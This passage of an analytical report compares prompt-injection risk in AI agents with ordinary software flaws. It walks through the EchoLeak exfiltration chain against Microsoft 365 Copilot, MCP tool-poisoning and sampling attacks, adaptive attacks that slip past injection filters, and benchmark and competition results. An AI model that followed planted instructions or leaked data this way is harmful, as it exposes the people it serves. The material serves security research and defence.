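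Access problems dominate the scan but account for only four of the 24 CVE records. This is probably because a scanner can flag every function without a permission check, while a CVE record usually requires someone to show that the missing check matters.

Kumar and colleagues also suggest that attackers can combine weaknesses. For example, 87% of servers with a weakness in their tools, such as an injection flaw, also had one in the category that includes access control. But missing authorisation alone appeared in 154 of the 191 servers, or 81%, so most servers with any other weakness would have one in that category even if the two were unrelated. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could get from one weakness to the next.

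### EchoLeak

A single attack can combine old and new flaws, which these totals don't show. In June 2025, Aim Security described EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. The employee whose data leaked didn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything in it.

| What happened | What made it possible |
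|---|---|
| The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for her. | Anyone could email her |
| Microsoft's detector for planted instructions did not flag the email. | The model: instructions in free text have no fixed form to check for |
| The employee later asked Copilot a question, and its retrieval system added the email to the model's input alongside internal documents. | The model: trusted and untrusted text shared one input |
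| The model picked out sensitive details and wrote them into the web address of an image. | The model: it followed the attacker's text |
| Copilot's filter for outside links missed a less common way of writing one. | Classic flaw: an incomplete output filter |
| The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the details out in the request. | Classic technique: leaking data through an image address |
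| The browser allowed images only from approved sites, but an approved Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker's server. | Classic flaw: a trusted server acting as a confused deputy |

The attacker needed both the web flaws and the model. The web flaws alone would have provided a way to send data out, but no access to the employee's documents. The model could read the documents, but couldn't have sent them anywhere if Copilot had removed every outside image from its answers.

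Ordinary code could therefore stop this leak, for example by blocking such images or closing the route through the approved service. But the model might still follow instructions in a planted email and give the employee a false answer, which requires no outgoing request.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. The case is therefore good evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that criminals were using such attacks.

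A 2026 flaw in Dive, a desktop program that connects a model to MCP servers, worked in almost the opposite way. According to He and colleagues, a specially made link could add an attacker's server to Dive, or replace an existing one, without asking the user clearly enough for permission. The attacker needed only a careless click from the user to install the server and didn't have to trick the model. Once the server was installed, the attacker could use it to give the model hostile tool descriptions. Dive's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-23523, by adding a stronger confirmation step. This long-established remedy also removes the newer danger of hostile tool descriptions, as long as the user pays attention.

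### Flaws that never get a CVE

EchoLeak might easily have left no public record. Microsoft began only in 2024 to publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services, including those that require no action from customers. Another company could fix a similar flaw on its own servers without telling anyone.

Prompt injection also fits poorly into CVE records, which normally name a product and its affected versions. Readers expect a later version to fix the problem, but if an attacker only has to persuade a model to give a customer false information, there may be no faulty version to name and no patch to install. Developers may also reject the report, as LlamaIndex's policy on SQL flaws suggests and as vendors did with Shaikh and Montaruli's reports on tool poisoning. CVE records therefore probably understate how many agent flaws depend on the model.

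The labels also have limitations. MITRE added its entry for prompt injection too late to label many of the flaws that Shen and colleagues studied. A single label also leaves out most of an attack like EchoLeak, which combined several weaknesses. MITRE is still adapting the catalogue. According to its *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 lets entries specify the stage of an AI system's development when a weakness arises and show that two weaknesses overlap.

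### Severity scores that ignore chance

CVSS scores are hard to interpret when an attack works only some of the time. In version 3.1 of the standard, part of the score measures how easy a flaw is to exploit:

Exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

Each factor after the first can take only a few values. Complexity is 0.77 if the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly, and 0.44 if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The formula has no input for a success rate.

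Suppose a plain-English request makes an agent delete a table in one attempt out of 20. The attacker can't expect any single attempt to work, but he can keep trying until one does. Neither of the CVSS values for attack complexity, low and high, describes this well. Changing the value from low to high would lower the score of a flaw like the one in LlamaIndex from 9.8 to 8.1, but the score would be the same whether the attack worked once in 20 attempts or once in 2,000.

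MCP-in-SoS has a different scoring problem. Kumar and colleagues rate each type of weakness using MITRE's general estimates:

Risk = (likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit × ways to introduce it) × (typical severity × number of consequences)

They then scale the result from 0 to 100. SQL injection gets 83.3, while the confused-deputy weakness behind many prompt injections gets 5. The researchers acknowledge that these scores may not reflect the danger, which depends on what the server can reach. A confused deputy with access to a company's email is more dangerous than one that can read only a weather forecast, which is nearly harmless.

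Neither score depends on which model an agent uses. The TicketOracle website would have received the same score in every test, even though some models carried out the attacks and others refused.

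## How should a study compare agents with ordinary software?

A classic exploit usually either works on a given version of a program or doesn't, while an attack on the support agent has a success rate. That rate can change whenever the shop switches models or edits a prompt, so a fair comparison needs a measure that means the same thing for both.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

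1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that every attempt fails. For an attack that works 2% of the time, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. With an attack that works 0.5% of the time, the attacker would need about 400 attempts for the same chance. The lower success rate protects the shop only if an attacker can't file 400 tickets unnoticed.

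A tester whose attack fails a hundred times in a row can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is no higher than about 3%. At a rate of 3%, an attacker who made another hundred attempts would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts are often not independent, though. In the TicketOracle tests, for example, all ten shared one conversation. An attacker may also improve his chances by learning from each failure, or the shop may block his account after the tenth odd ticket.

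An average success rate can also hide large differences between attacks. Suppose a tester tries 50 attacks on each of two agents and finds an average success rate of 2% for both. Every attack works 2% of the time against the first agent, while one attack always works against the second and the other 49 never do. After 100 attempts at each attack, about 43 of the 50 will have succeeded at least once against the first agent, but only one against the second.

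The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, saw a milder version of this in early 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes planting instructions for five malicious tasks, such as running a script from an untrusted address or emailing out the user's largest files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder than others, and the hardest can also be the most harmful, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

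Success rates from competitions need similar care. Damianakis and Psounis report that about 2% of the distinct submissions in two public prompt injection competitions achieved their goal. That 2% does not belong in the formula, because the submissions were different texts. Some would probably fail on every attempt, and others would work most of the time.

### Success rates that measure different things

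Studies don't always make clear how many attempts an attack was allowed when they report its success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in research on jailbreaking, which means trying to get a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. One study it discusses reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. But the new attack chose the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

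Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, with its randomness set high. Within 50 attempts, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in an earlier comparison scored 88% on this model, although a different judge decided what counted as a success. A study that attributes an attack's success to its wording should therefore also measure how often plain requests succeed when repeated.

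### The benchmarks of 2024

Three benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, shaped early research on agent security. All three plant instructions in what an agent reads, but they define success differently. The step and tool counts below are averages per task from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

| | InjecAgent | Agent Security Bench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available | 2 | 3 | 20 |
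| Steps in a normal task | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| What counts as a successful attack | The model follows the planted instruction | The agent calls an attacker's tool | The simulated environment ends up in the state the attacker wanted |
| Measures normal usefulness | No | Yes, but poorly | Yes |

**InjecAgent** has 1,054 test cases in which a prewritten tool result contains the attack. According to Syed and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent originally followed the attacker in about one case in four. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured 8.3% for the newer GPT-4o. An "enhanced" version of the attacks succeeded in only 3.8% of cases, probably because its wording was so obviously malicious. The benchmark doesn't test whether the agent can do its job, so an agent that ignored every request would get a perfect score.

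Agent Security Bench is broader, with over 400 tools and 16 types of attack. But it adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose it, and counts the attack as successful if the agent calls it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, the attack success rate fell from about 74% to 9%. A model could also get full marks for usefulness by calling every tool, because the tools return fixed text whatever the arguments.

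**AgentDojo**, from researchers at ETH Zurich, is the best of the three for comparing agents with ordinary software. It simulates office work, banking, travel booking and a team chat. It puts attack text in places such as emails or files, then uses fixed code to check whether, for example, money has moved. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found errors in it. Some attacks overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attacker. One check also marked a task as failed if the agent sent an extra message. After they corrected such problems, GPT-4o's score for completing its normal tasks under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

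AgentDojo also tests only one session at a time. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares this with testing a website for reflected cross-site scripting, where a script runs as soon as a page sends it back, but not for stored cross-site scripting. A single-session test would miss a false address for returns that an agent saves today and gives to a customer next week.

InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench test only as far as the model's decision to call a tool. AgentDojo also checks what the call changes, but only in a simulated inbox or bank account. It couldn't have found the flaw in bytebot, which depended on how a real command line handled a file path. CAISI therefore extended AgentDojo by giving the agent a real command line inside a container. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) likewise calls for tests in which tools actually run and the system keeps its state between tasks.

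### Newer benchmarks and public competitions

WASP, a 2025 benchmark for agents that use websites, measures separately whether an agent starts following an attacker's instructions and whether it completes the attacker's task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. The agents often started following the attacker but couldn't complete the task, so the WASP paper describes much of the remaining protection as "security by incompetence". That protection will weaken as agents improve.

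AgentDyn, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, extends AgentDojo with longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Its 60 tasks take 7.1 steps on average, and all of them require the agent to change its plan, compared with only six of AgentDojo's 97. The environment also contains instructions that the agent should follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in, so an agent that ignores everything it reads can no longer score well. Attackers can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an advertisement, whereas AgentDojo sometimes puts the attack in a website owner's text.

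AgentDyn has its own weaknesses as a measure of risk. Li and colleagues admit that its attacks are weak against the latest models. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because the agents kept stopping to do so. This removed a check that might stop an attack in a real product.

Public competitions have become an important alternative because participants invent new attacks during the test. Gray Swan, a company that hosts such a competition, worked with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers on *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The paper describes a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has continued the competition, and *Beam Model Technical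 Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

### A paired test for the shop

These benchmarks and competitions compare agents with one another, so they can't show how much of the risk comes from the model. To measure that, the shop could build two versions of its help desk on a test server. Both would have the same functions, database account, mail account and network access, and the attacker would have an ordinary customer account in each. Fixed code would choose the function calls in one version, and the model would choose them in the other.

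Kim and colleagues list seven features of an agent's design that affect security, which the shop could use as a checklist. The shop would vary the workflow and keep the other six the same: input trustworthiness, access to sensitive data, permitted actions, memory, tools and the user interface. For example, both versions might accept the same written ticket, even if the fixed code read only the order number and filed the rest.

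For the `query_orders` function, if the form uses a parameterised query while the agent can write any SQL, the study compares two database interfaces as well as two ways of choosing calls. The shop can separate these effects by testing four versions. The table shows how an attacker might try to read someone else's order in each.

| | Fixed code chooses the calls | The model chooses the calls |
|---|---|---|
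| `query_orders` accepts any SQL | Type SQL into a field that careless code joins to the query | Persuade the model to write a query for other customers' orders |
| `query_orders` accepts an order number | Enter another customer's number | Persuade the model to enter another customer's number |

Comparing the two cells in a row shows the effect of the model, and comparing the two cells in a column shows the effect of the narrower function. If an ownership check blocks both attacks in the bottom row, that old remedy works equally well with and without the model, at least for this goal.

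The study could then give the attacker a list of goals and a fixed number of attempts at each, such as 100, and measure the share of goals he reaches. This would allow a comparison between flaws that either work or don't and flaws that work only some of the time. An attacker might read another customer's order on his first attempt through the careless form and on his fortieth through the agent, and both would count. The study should also report the success rate per attempt, because a real attacker might make more or fewer attempts.

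Each attempt should start with a restored database and a new conversation, except in tests of the agent's memory. Researchers also need to record the exact model, prompts and settings, just as a tester records a program's version number.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses the same text against every target, while in an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the target and changes approach when something fails. Fixed attacks are easy to repeat, which makes them useful for checking whether an update has made an agent less secure, but they can make an agent look much safer than it is.

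Testing an agent only with fixed attacks can understate its vulnerability, as CAISI showed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo's office tests succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on others. The best succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. The problem with fixed attacks has probably grown since then, because Li and colleagues think developers have trained many newer models on the common attack templates.

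Adaptive attackers also expose defences that work only on familiar attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a filter in which a second model rewrites each tool result to remove any planted instructions. It stopped every standard attack in AgentDojo's team-chat tests. When they disguised the attacks as harmless metadata and had another model revise the failed attacks over ten rounds, 30% got through.

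The target used to develop the attacks also matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. The organisers published 95 attacks that succeeded against a Qwen model, and none worked on any closed model in the competition. A developer who tested one of those closed models with the published set would therefore learn very little from a perfect score.

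The web form should face adaptive attackers too. An experienced tester should get as much time to break it as a prompt injection specialist gets with the agent. Otherwise, the form might look safer only because nobody tried very hard to break it. Ideally, mixed teams would attack both versions, with half starting on each, so that what they learn from the first version doesn't skew the comparison.

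### Deciding whether an attack worked

Many studies use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. This is convenient, but it can make one system look more vulnerable than another when they are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues write the average measured rate as

measured rate = d × a + f × (1 − a),

where a is the true success rate, d is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

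In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge detects 90% of the first system's successes but also counts 30% of its failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. It detects fewer of the second system's successes and miscounts fewer of its failures, so the measured rate is 46%. Checking only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors created this gap.

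The shop can often avoid a judge by checking the state of the system after each attempt:

- **Reading someone's data:** the researchers put a unique fake address in another customer's record and check whether it reaches the attacker.
- **Changing data:** they compare the database with a copy from before the attempt.
- **Reaching an internal server:** they look for the request in that server's log.
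- **Sending an email:** they check the recipients and contents on a test mail server.

These checks work equally well for the form and the agent because they don't depend on the attacker's method. The researchers should still record each function call, since an attack can fail even when the model offers no protection. For example, the model may submit a harmful query that the database then rejects.

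State checks can't detect every kind of harm. If the agent falsely tells a customer that her refund has gone through, the database may look normal. The study would need a human or a model to judge such answers, and it should report the judge's errors separately for the form and the agent.

### Controls and normal work

A failed attack is hard to interpret if the target could never have carried it out. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent each malicious task as an ordinary request from its user. If the agent can't email a file when its own user asks, failing to email one for an attacker doesn't show that it is secure. This check is a positive control, a test that should succeed if the experiment works. For the web form, researchers could check that their attack tools work by running them on a copy with a known SQL injection flaw.

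A negative control is a test in which the harmful result should not occur. The shop would run the same tickets without the attacks and count how often the agent still exposed data or changed the wrong order. Agents sometimes make such errors without being attacked, so a study that lacked this control might blame an attacker for an ordinary mistake.

The study also has to measure how much useful work each version does. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend three figures for every agent: the share of normal tasks it completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. The attack success rate isn't enough on its own. In an example from Li and colleagues, a filter that looks for planted instructions cut the attack success rate on a GPT-4o agent from 38% to under 1%, but it also cut the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 53% to zero.

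A form that handles only late deliveries has fewer ways to go wrong than an agent that answers any question about an order, but it also does less for customers. A study should therefore compare attacks on the form and the agent during tasks that both can do, then report separately what the agent's extra abilities add to its usefulness and its risk.

### Unit 42's test of two frameworks

In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used part of this design. It built an investment assistant twice, once with CrewAI and once with AutoGen, two open-source agent frameworks. Both versions had the same instructions, language models and tools. In each, one agent talked to the user and passed tasks to two others, which could read web pages, use a database of share portfolios, look up share prices and run Python code.

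The researchers tried nine attack scenarios on both versions. The table groups the scenarios by whether a similar test is possible on an application without a model.

| Scenarios | Counterpart without a model |
|---|---|
| Listing the agents; extracting their instructions; extracting their tool descriptions | None, because fixed code doesn't follow written instructions that a visitor could ask it to reveal |
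| Reaching a server on the internal network | A form that fetches any link a visitor enters |
| Stealing credential files; stealing a cloud access token | A site that runs visitors' code with too little isolation |
| SQL injection through a tool | The same flaw behind a form field |
| Reading another user's transaction by giving its number | The same missing ownership check |
| Leaking a user's conversation through a planted web page | Only a loose one, such as cross-site scripting |

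Unit 42 concluded that most of the vulnerabilities came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, and were largely independent of the framework. The study's design supports this reasonably well, since the problems remained when the framework changed. A developer who found one of these flaws in a CrewAI application would have little reason to expect that moving to AutoGen would fix it.

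Unit 42's evidence is weaker than a paired experiment could provide. The researchers gave no success rates or numbers of attempts, so one framework could have been much harder to attack than the other. They also worded the attacks differently to suit how each framework passes tasks between agents. A real attacker would do the same, but it means that both the framework and the wording changed between tests.

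Unit 42 also wrote that the risks aren't specific to any model, but the experiment can't show this because both versions used the same models. The report promotes Palo Alto Networks' own products for protecting agents, which is another reason to want numbers that others can check.

The test also can't show what the model added to the risk, because both versions had one. The SQL injection scenario suggests that a model could either raise or lower the risk. The attacker could reach the vulnerable tool through plain-language requests, but he had to limit his query to 20 rows so the answer would fit within the model's output limit. Unit 42 published its code, so other researchers could add a version in which ordinary code calls the same tools, then repeat every attack often enough to measure the difference.

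## What did experiments on function calling and MCP find?

Two studies provide the success rates that Unit 42's test lacked, comparing agents that reach their tools through MCP with agents that don't. Their results seem to contradict each other. Agents without MCP were easier to attack in one study, but MCP roughly doubled the attackers' success rate in the other.

An MCP agent normally uses function calling too, although researchers often call these two designs "function calling" and "MCP", as if a developer had to choose between them. The designs differ in where the function runs. Without MCP, the shop keeps `send_email` in its own program, and with MCP it uses the mail company's server.

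### 3,250 attacks on seven models

In *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues built agents with finance and healthcare tools, making one version with function calling and one with MCP. Both versions used the same models, equivalent tools and default settings. They ran 3,250 attack scenarios, three times each, on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o1 and Claude 3.7, through the cloud services Azure and AWS.

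They describe an agent with two formulas:

O = Fₙ(Fₚ)

R = ρ(r(S, U, T), O)

The model reasons (r) about the system prompt S, the user's request U and the available tools T, then picks a function Fₙ and its arguments Fₚ. The function returns an output O, which the model works (ρ) into its response R. Each of the seven letters is a place to attack. Gasmi and colleagues illustrate them with a bank's agent:

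| Attack surface | Normal content | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (S) | A rule that large transfers need an identity check | Text in the conversation claims that the rule has changed |
| User's request (U) | A request to transfer money | The request includes a fake maintenance notice that switches off checks |
| Tool set (T) | Functions for balances, transfers and identity checks | The attacker adds a transfer function that needs no authentication |
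| Function name (Fₙ) | The model picks the identity check | The attacker replaces it with the transfer function |
| Arguments (Fₚ) | An amount and a recipient | The attacker changes both |
| Tool output (O) | The identity check failed | The attacker changes "failed" to "verified" |
| Response (R) | The agent tells the customer that a transfer failed | The attacker changes this to say that it went through |

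The researchers used six types of attack. Direct and indirect prompt injection target the model. The other four target the software around it:

- **JSON injection** alters the structured text that carries a function's name, arguments or output.
- **Denial of service** exhausts the agent's resources.
- **Man-in-the-middle attacks** intercept and change messages between the agent and its tools.
- **Tool injection** adds an unauthorised tool.

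Single attacks made up 40% of the scenarios. Another 30% were composed attacks, in which one attack sets up another, such as a prompt injection that switches off input checks before a JSON injection. The remaining 30% were chains of up to five steps that follow the agent's work from request to response.

Three language models wrote many of the scenarios, and security researchers checked and improved 30% of those. One of the three, DeepSeek-R1, also judged whether each attack had succeeded, without knowing which version of the agent it was judging. On 300 cases, its agreement with human experts was κ = 0.84. This measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

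κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If half of the attacks succeeded, a κ of 0.84 would mean that the judge and the experts agreed on 92% of cases. That is good agreement, but Gasmi and colleagues don't give separate error rates for function calling and MCP, so the judge's mistakes could still have skewed the comparison between them.

### Function calling did worse overall

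These are the attack success rates for the two versions:

| | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the model | 59% | 68.28% |
| Attacks on the software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

Gasmi and colleagues attribute the high rate for attacks on the software to function calling's centralised design. The tool list, the calls and the results all pass through one program, so a change in one place quickly affects the rest. With MCP, the server is a separate program that the attacker also has to compromise. But they think MCP passes more text to the model, which creates more opportunities for prompt injection. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them by changing one feature at a time.

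The results for composed attacks fit the same explanation. Composing attacks raised the success rate from 56% to 70% with function calling but lowered it from 60% to 51.32% with MCP. Denial-of-service attacks never worked on their own because the cloud providers blocked them, but they sometimes got through inside a prompt injection. Five-step chains succeeded 91% to 96% of the time with either design.

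### The overall ranking depends on the mix of attacks

The overall rates appear to be simple averages of the rates for the two families of attack. For function calling, the average of 59% and 87.98% is 73.49%. For MCP, the average of 68.28% and 57% is 62.64%, which matches the reported 62.59% if the 57% is rounded. The same calculation gives about 74% for function calling on both Azure and AWS, as the paper reports.

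A plain average treats the two families as equally important. If attacks on the software make up a share w of all attacks, the overall rates are

function calling = 87.98w + 59(1 − w)

MCP = 57w + 68.28(1 − w).

The two rates are equal when w is about 0.23, meaning that about 23% of attacks target the software. Function calling looks worse above that share, and MCP looks worse below it. At 10%, the rates would be about 62% for function calling and 67% for MCP.

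The shop would therefore need to know who is likely to attack it. A customer using the chat window can't intercept messages between the agent and its tools, so nearly all of his attacks would go through the model. Based on these figures, function calling would be slightly safer against him, despite its worse overall score.

### Chains that get easier as they get longer

Gasmi and colleagues define a chain so that each step runs only if the one before it succeeded. They calculate its success rate by multiplying the success rates of the steps:

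P(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step k, given all earlier steps)

Under the formula, adding a step can't raise a chain's chance of success, because no probability is greater than 1. Yet the paper reports that success with function calling on Azure rose from 35% for one-step chains to 95% for five-step chains. A five-step chain that begins with a 35% step should succeed at most 35% of the time. The longer chains may have started with easier attacks, but in that case the experiment varied the attacks as well as the chain length.

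The numbers make more sense if the judge counted a chain as successful when any of its steps worked. Five independent attempts that each succeed 35% of the time produce at least one success in

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88%

of cases. For MCP on AWS, where the reported rate rose from 51% to 91%, the same calculation gives 97%. Neither prediction is exact, but both are far closer than the product formula, which gives about 0.5% and 3% if every step is as hard as the first.

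The refusal rates support the same conclusion. For five-step chains on Azure, the paper reports 95% success and 32% refusals. If both figures count whole chains, at least 27% of the chains were both refused and successful. That could happen if the agent refused one step and carried out another.

An attacker who completes one step of a bank fraud may still be far from receiving any money, so the 91% to 96% figure is poor evidence that long attacks usually reach their final goal.

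The rates for single attacks vary as well:

| Where the figure appears | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of single attacks | About 50% for most types | About 50% for most types |
| Comparison with composed attacks | 56% | 60% |
| Comparison with older benchmarks | 45.3% | 38.7% |

These figures may come from different subsets of the tests, but the paper doesn't say so, and the safer design differs between the two lower rows. The comparison with older benchmarks also gives composed attacks a success rate of 67.4% to 73.8%, a range that excludes MCP's 51.32%.

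Gasmi and colleagues also conclude that models with advanced reasoning detect more attacks but are easier to exploit, but their figures don't support either claim. They list o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 as reasoning models. The two models with the highest attack success rates, Claude 3.5 (75%) and GPT-4.1 (72%), aren't on that list. The reasoning models refused 17.8% of attacks on average, slightly less than the 18.37% refused by Claude Haiku, which isn't on the list either.

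### Attackers who are already inside

Several attacks on the software require the attacker to have a lot of control beforehand. The attacker must be able to alter messages inside the bank's system to change a recipient after the model has chosen one, or to turn "failed" into "verified". They must control the tool list to add a transfer function. The high success rate measures what an attacker can do with this control, but not how easily they could gain it.

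An ordinary program would be vulnerable in a similar way. If an attacker can change the recipient after the shop's web form has selected the customer's address, the confirmation email goes to the attacker. Gasmi and colleagues didn't attack a conventional program, so their 87.98% figure isn't evidence that agents handle such attacks any worse. They used deliberately vulnerable and well-secured agents as controls, but those only check whether the test can detect a successful attack.

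The bank example also puts the transfer limit in the system prompt. One attack raises the amount and adds an argument that overrides the limit. This works only if the transfer function accepts such an argument or doesn't check the limit itself, so a bank could prevent it in ordinary code.

According to Gasmi and colleagues, an attacker could inject tools into the function-calling version by intercepting its traffic, but had to compromise the server to do the same with MCP. Part of MCP's advantage over function calling may therefore come from the access the researchers assumed the attacker had.

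### Maloyan and Namiot's opposite result

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, give the attacker a different starting point. He controls one of the MCP servers connected to an agent, or can plant text in something a server retrieves. They looked for weaknesses in the December 2024 version of the standard and identified three:

- **Unverified capabilities:** a server declares what it can do, and the client can't check the claim. A server that first offered only documents could later ask for more.
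- **Unlabelled sampling requests:** through a feature called sampling, a server can ask the host's model to write something. The server may label its own text as coming from the user. None of the three hosts that the researchers examined, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, showed users the difference.
- **No boundaries between servers:** a result from one server can influence the agent's calls to another.

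To measure how much MCP adds to the risk, the researchers prepared 847 scenarios, adapting 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo and writing 137 for MCP. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with five MCP servers. Four servers handled files, Git, a database and Slack messages, and the fifth was deliberately hostile. For the baseline, the agent called equivalent functions directly, with the same attack text and prompting approach. The researchers added a delay to these direct calls to match MCP's.

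| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Sampling request | Not applicable | 67.2% | |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise this as a 23–41% increase in attack success. However, these figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest difference, 16.6 percentage points. In relative terms, the success rates rose by 53% to 211%. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) repeats the claim that MCP integrations are 23–41% "more susceptible".

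Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), corrects the range to 16.6–41.6 percentage points. It also gives MCP's average as 53.7%, the unweighted average across the three attacks that both versions faced. This is a fairer comparison because the baseline's 26.4% is the average across the same three attacks.

### Why would MCP make the model easier to fool?

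This experiment isolates the effect of MCP better than Gasmi and colleagues' does, because it uses equivalent tools and the same attack text in both versions. But that makes the large difference harder to explain, since the model receives one sequence of tokens with or without MCP. Even without MCP, the output of one function can influence the next call, so the lack of boundaries between servers isn't unique to MCP.

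The MCP version must have changed the model's input or how the program handled the model's output. For example, it may have presented the tools differently or placed their results elsewhere in the input. Maloyan and Namiot logged the messages between clients and servers, but they don't compare the model's input in the two versions. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the extra risk comes from the standard or from their implementation of it.

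The researchers also varied the number of servers while keeping one under the attacker's control. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. Each new connection may add risk, but the increase could also come from the additional tools that more servers provide. The researchers didn't test an agent without MCP that had the same additional tools.

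The sampling attacks are better evidence that a rule in the standard can affect security. MCP lets a server put text into the model's input under the user's name, which an ordinary function call doesn't. The attacks' success rates ranged from 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.1% for Llama. The fix would be fairly simple, since the host knows which server sent the request and could label it.

### AttestMCP

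Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP, which borrows most of its parts from ordinary network security:

1. An authority, such as the maker of the host, checks a server's identity and issues a signed certificate that lists its permitted capabilities.
2. Each message carries a code calculated from its contents and a secret key, so the recipient can detect a forged or altered message.
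3. A time stamp and a single-use number stop an attacker from recording a valid message and sending it again.
4. The host labels every sampling request with the name of the server that sent it.
5. The user has to approve any flow of data from one server to another.

Maloyan and Namiot report that AttestMCP cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. The typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds for a server's first message and 2.4 milliseconds once the client had stored the server's certificate, which is very short compared with the time a model takes to respond.

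That result is probably too favourable. Their separate test of the boundary between servers shows a large trade-off between security and usefulness:

| Data flow between servers | Success of cross-server attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed, as in MCP | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

By default, AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user before letting data flow between servers. But the reported success rate of cross-server attacks, 8.7%, is the rate for a setting that never allows this flow, and an agent with that setting would fail at more than a third of its tasks. If the rate under the default setting is really 31.7%, the overall figure of 12.4% is too low. Even the 31.7% rate depends on users reading each request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may get into the habit of clicking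 "Allow".

The overall figures don't fit the individual results either. With AttestMCP, the four types of attack succeed 18.4%, 14.2%, 8.7% and 11.3% of the time. Any weighting of the four MCP rates that produces the original 52.8% gives at least 13.8% with AttestMCP, not the reported 12.4%. The gap is small, but it means the two overall figures can't both be averages over the same mix of attacks.

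The thesis describes a later version of AttestMCP and is clearer about what each part can do. A signature shows which program sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not why the agent made the call. If a planted ticket tricks the shop's agent into emailing a customer's address to a stranger, the signature is still valid because the shop's own client sends the call.

The later version therefore relies mainly on a table of permitted tools and arguments for each session. The program creates the table before the agent reads any untrusted text, and the model can't change it. An attacker can misuse only what the table permits, but if it lets the agent email any address, the attack in the planted ticket still works.

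Message signatures thus work as well against forged or altered messages in function-calling agents as they do in ordinary software, but they don't help when a model has followed the wrong instructions. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that the protocol can't prevent injection through legitimately retrieved content.

### The two studies agree about attacks on the model

The studies conflict only in their overall rankings. When Gasmi and colleagues attacked the model, the attacks succeeded more often with MCP (68.28%) than with function calling (59%). Nearly all of Maloyan and Namiot's attacks also work by feeding text to the model, and MCP did worse in that study too.

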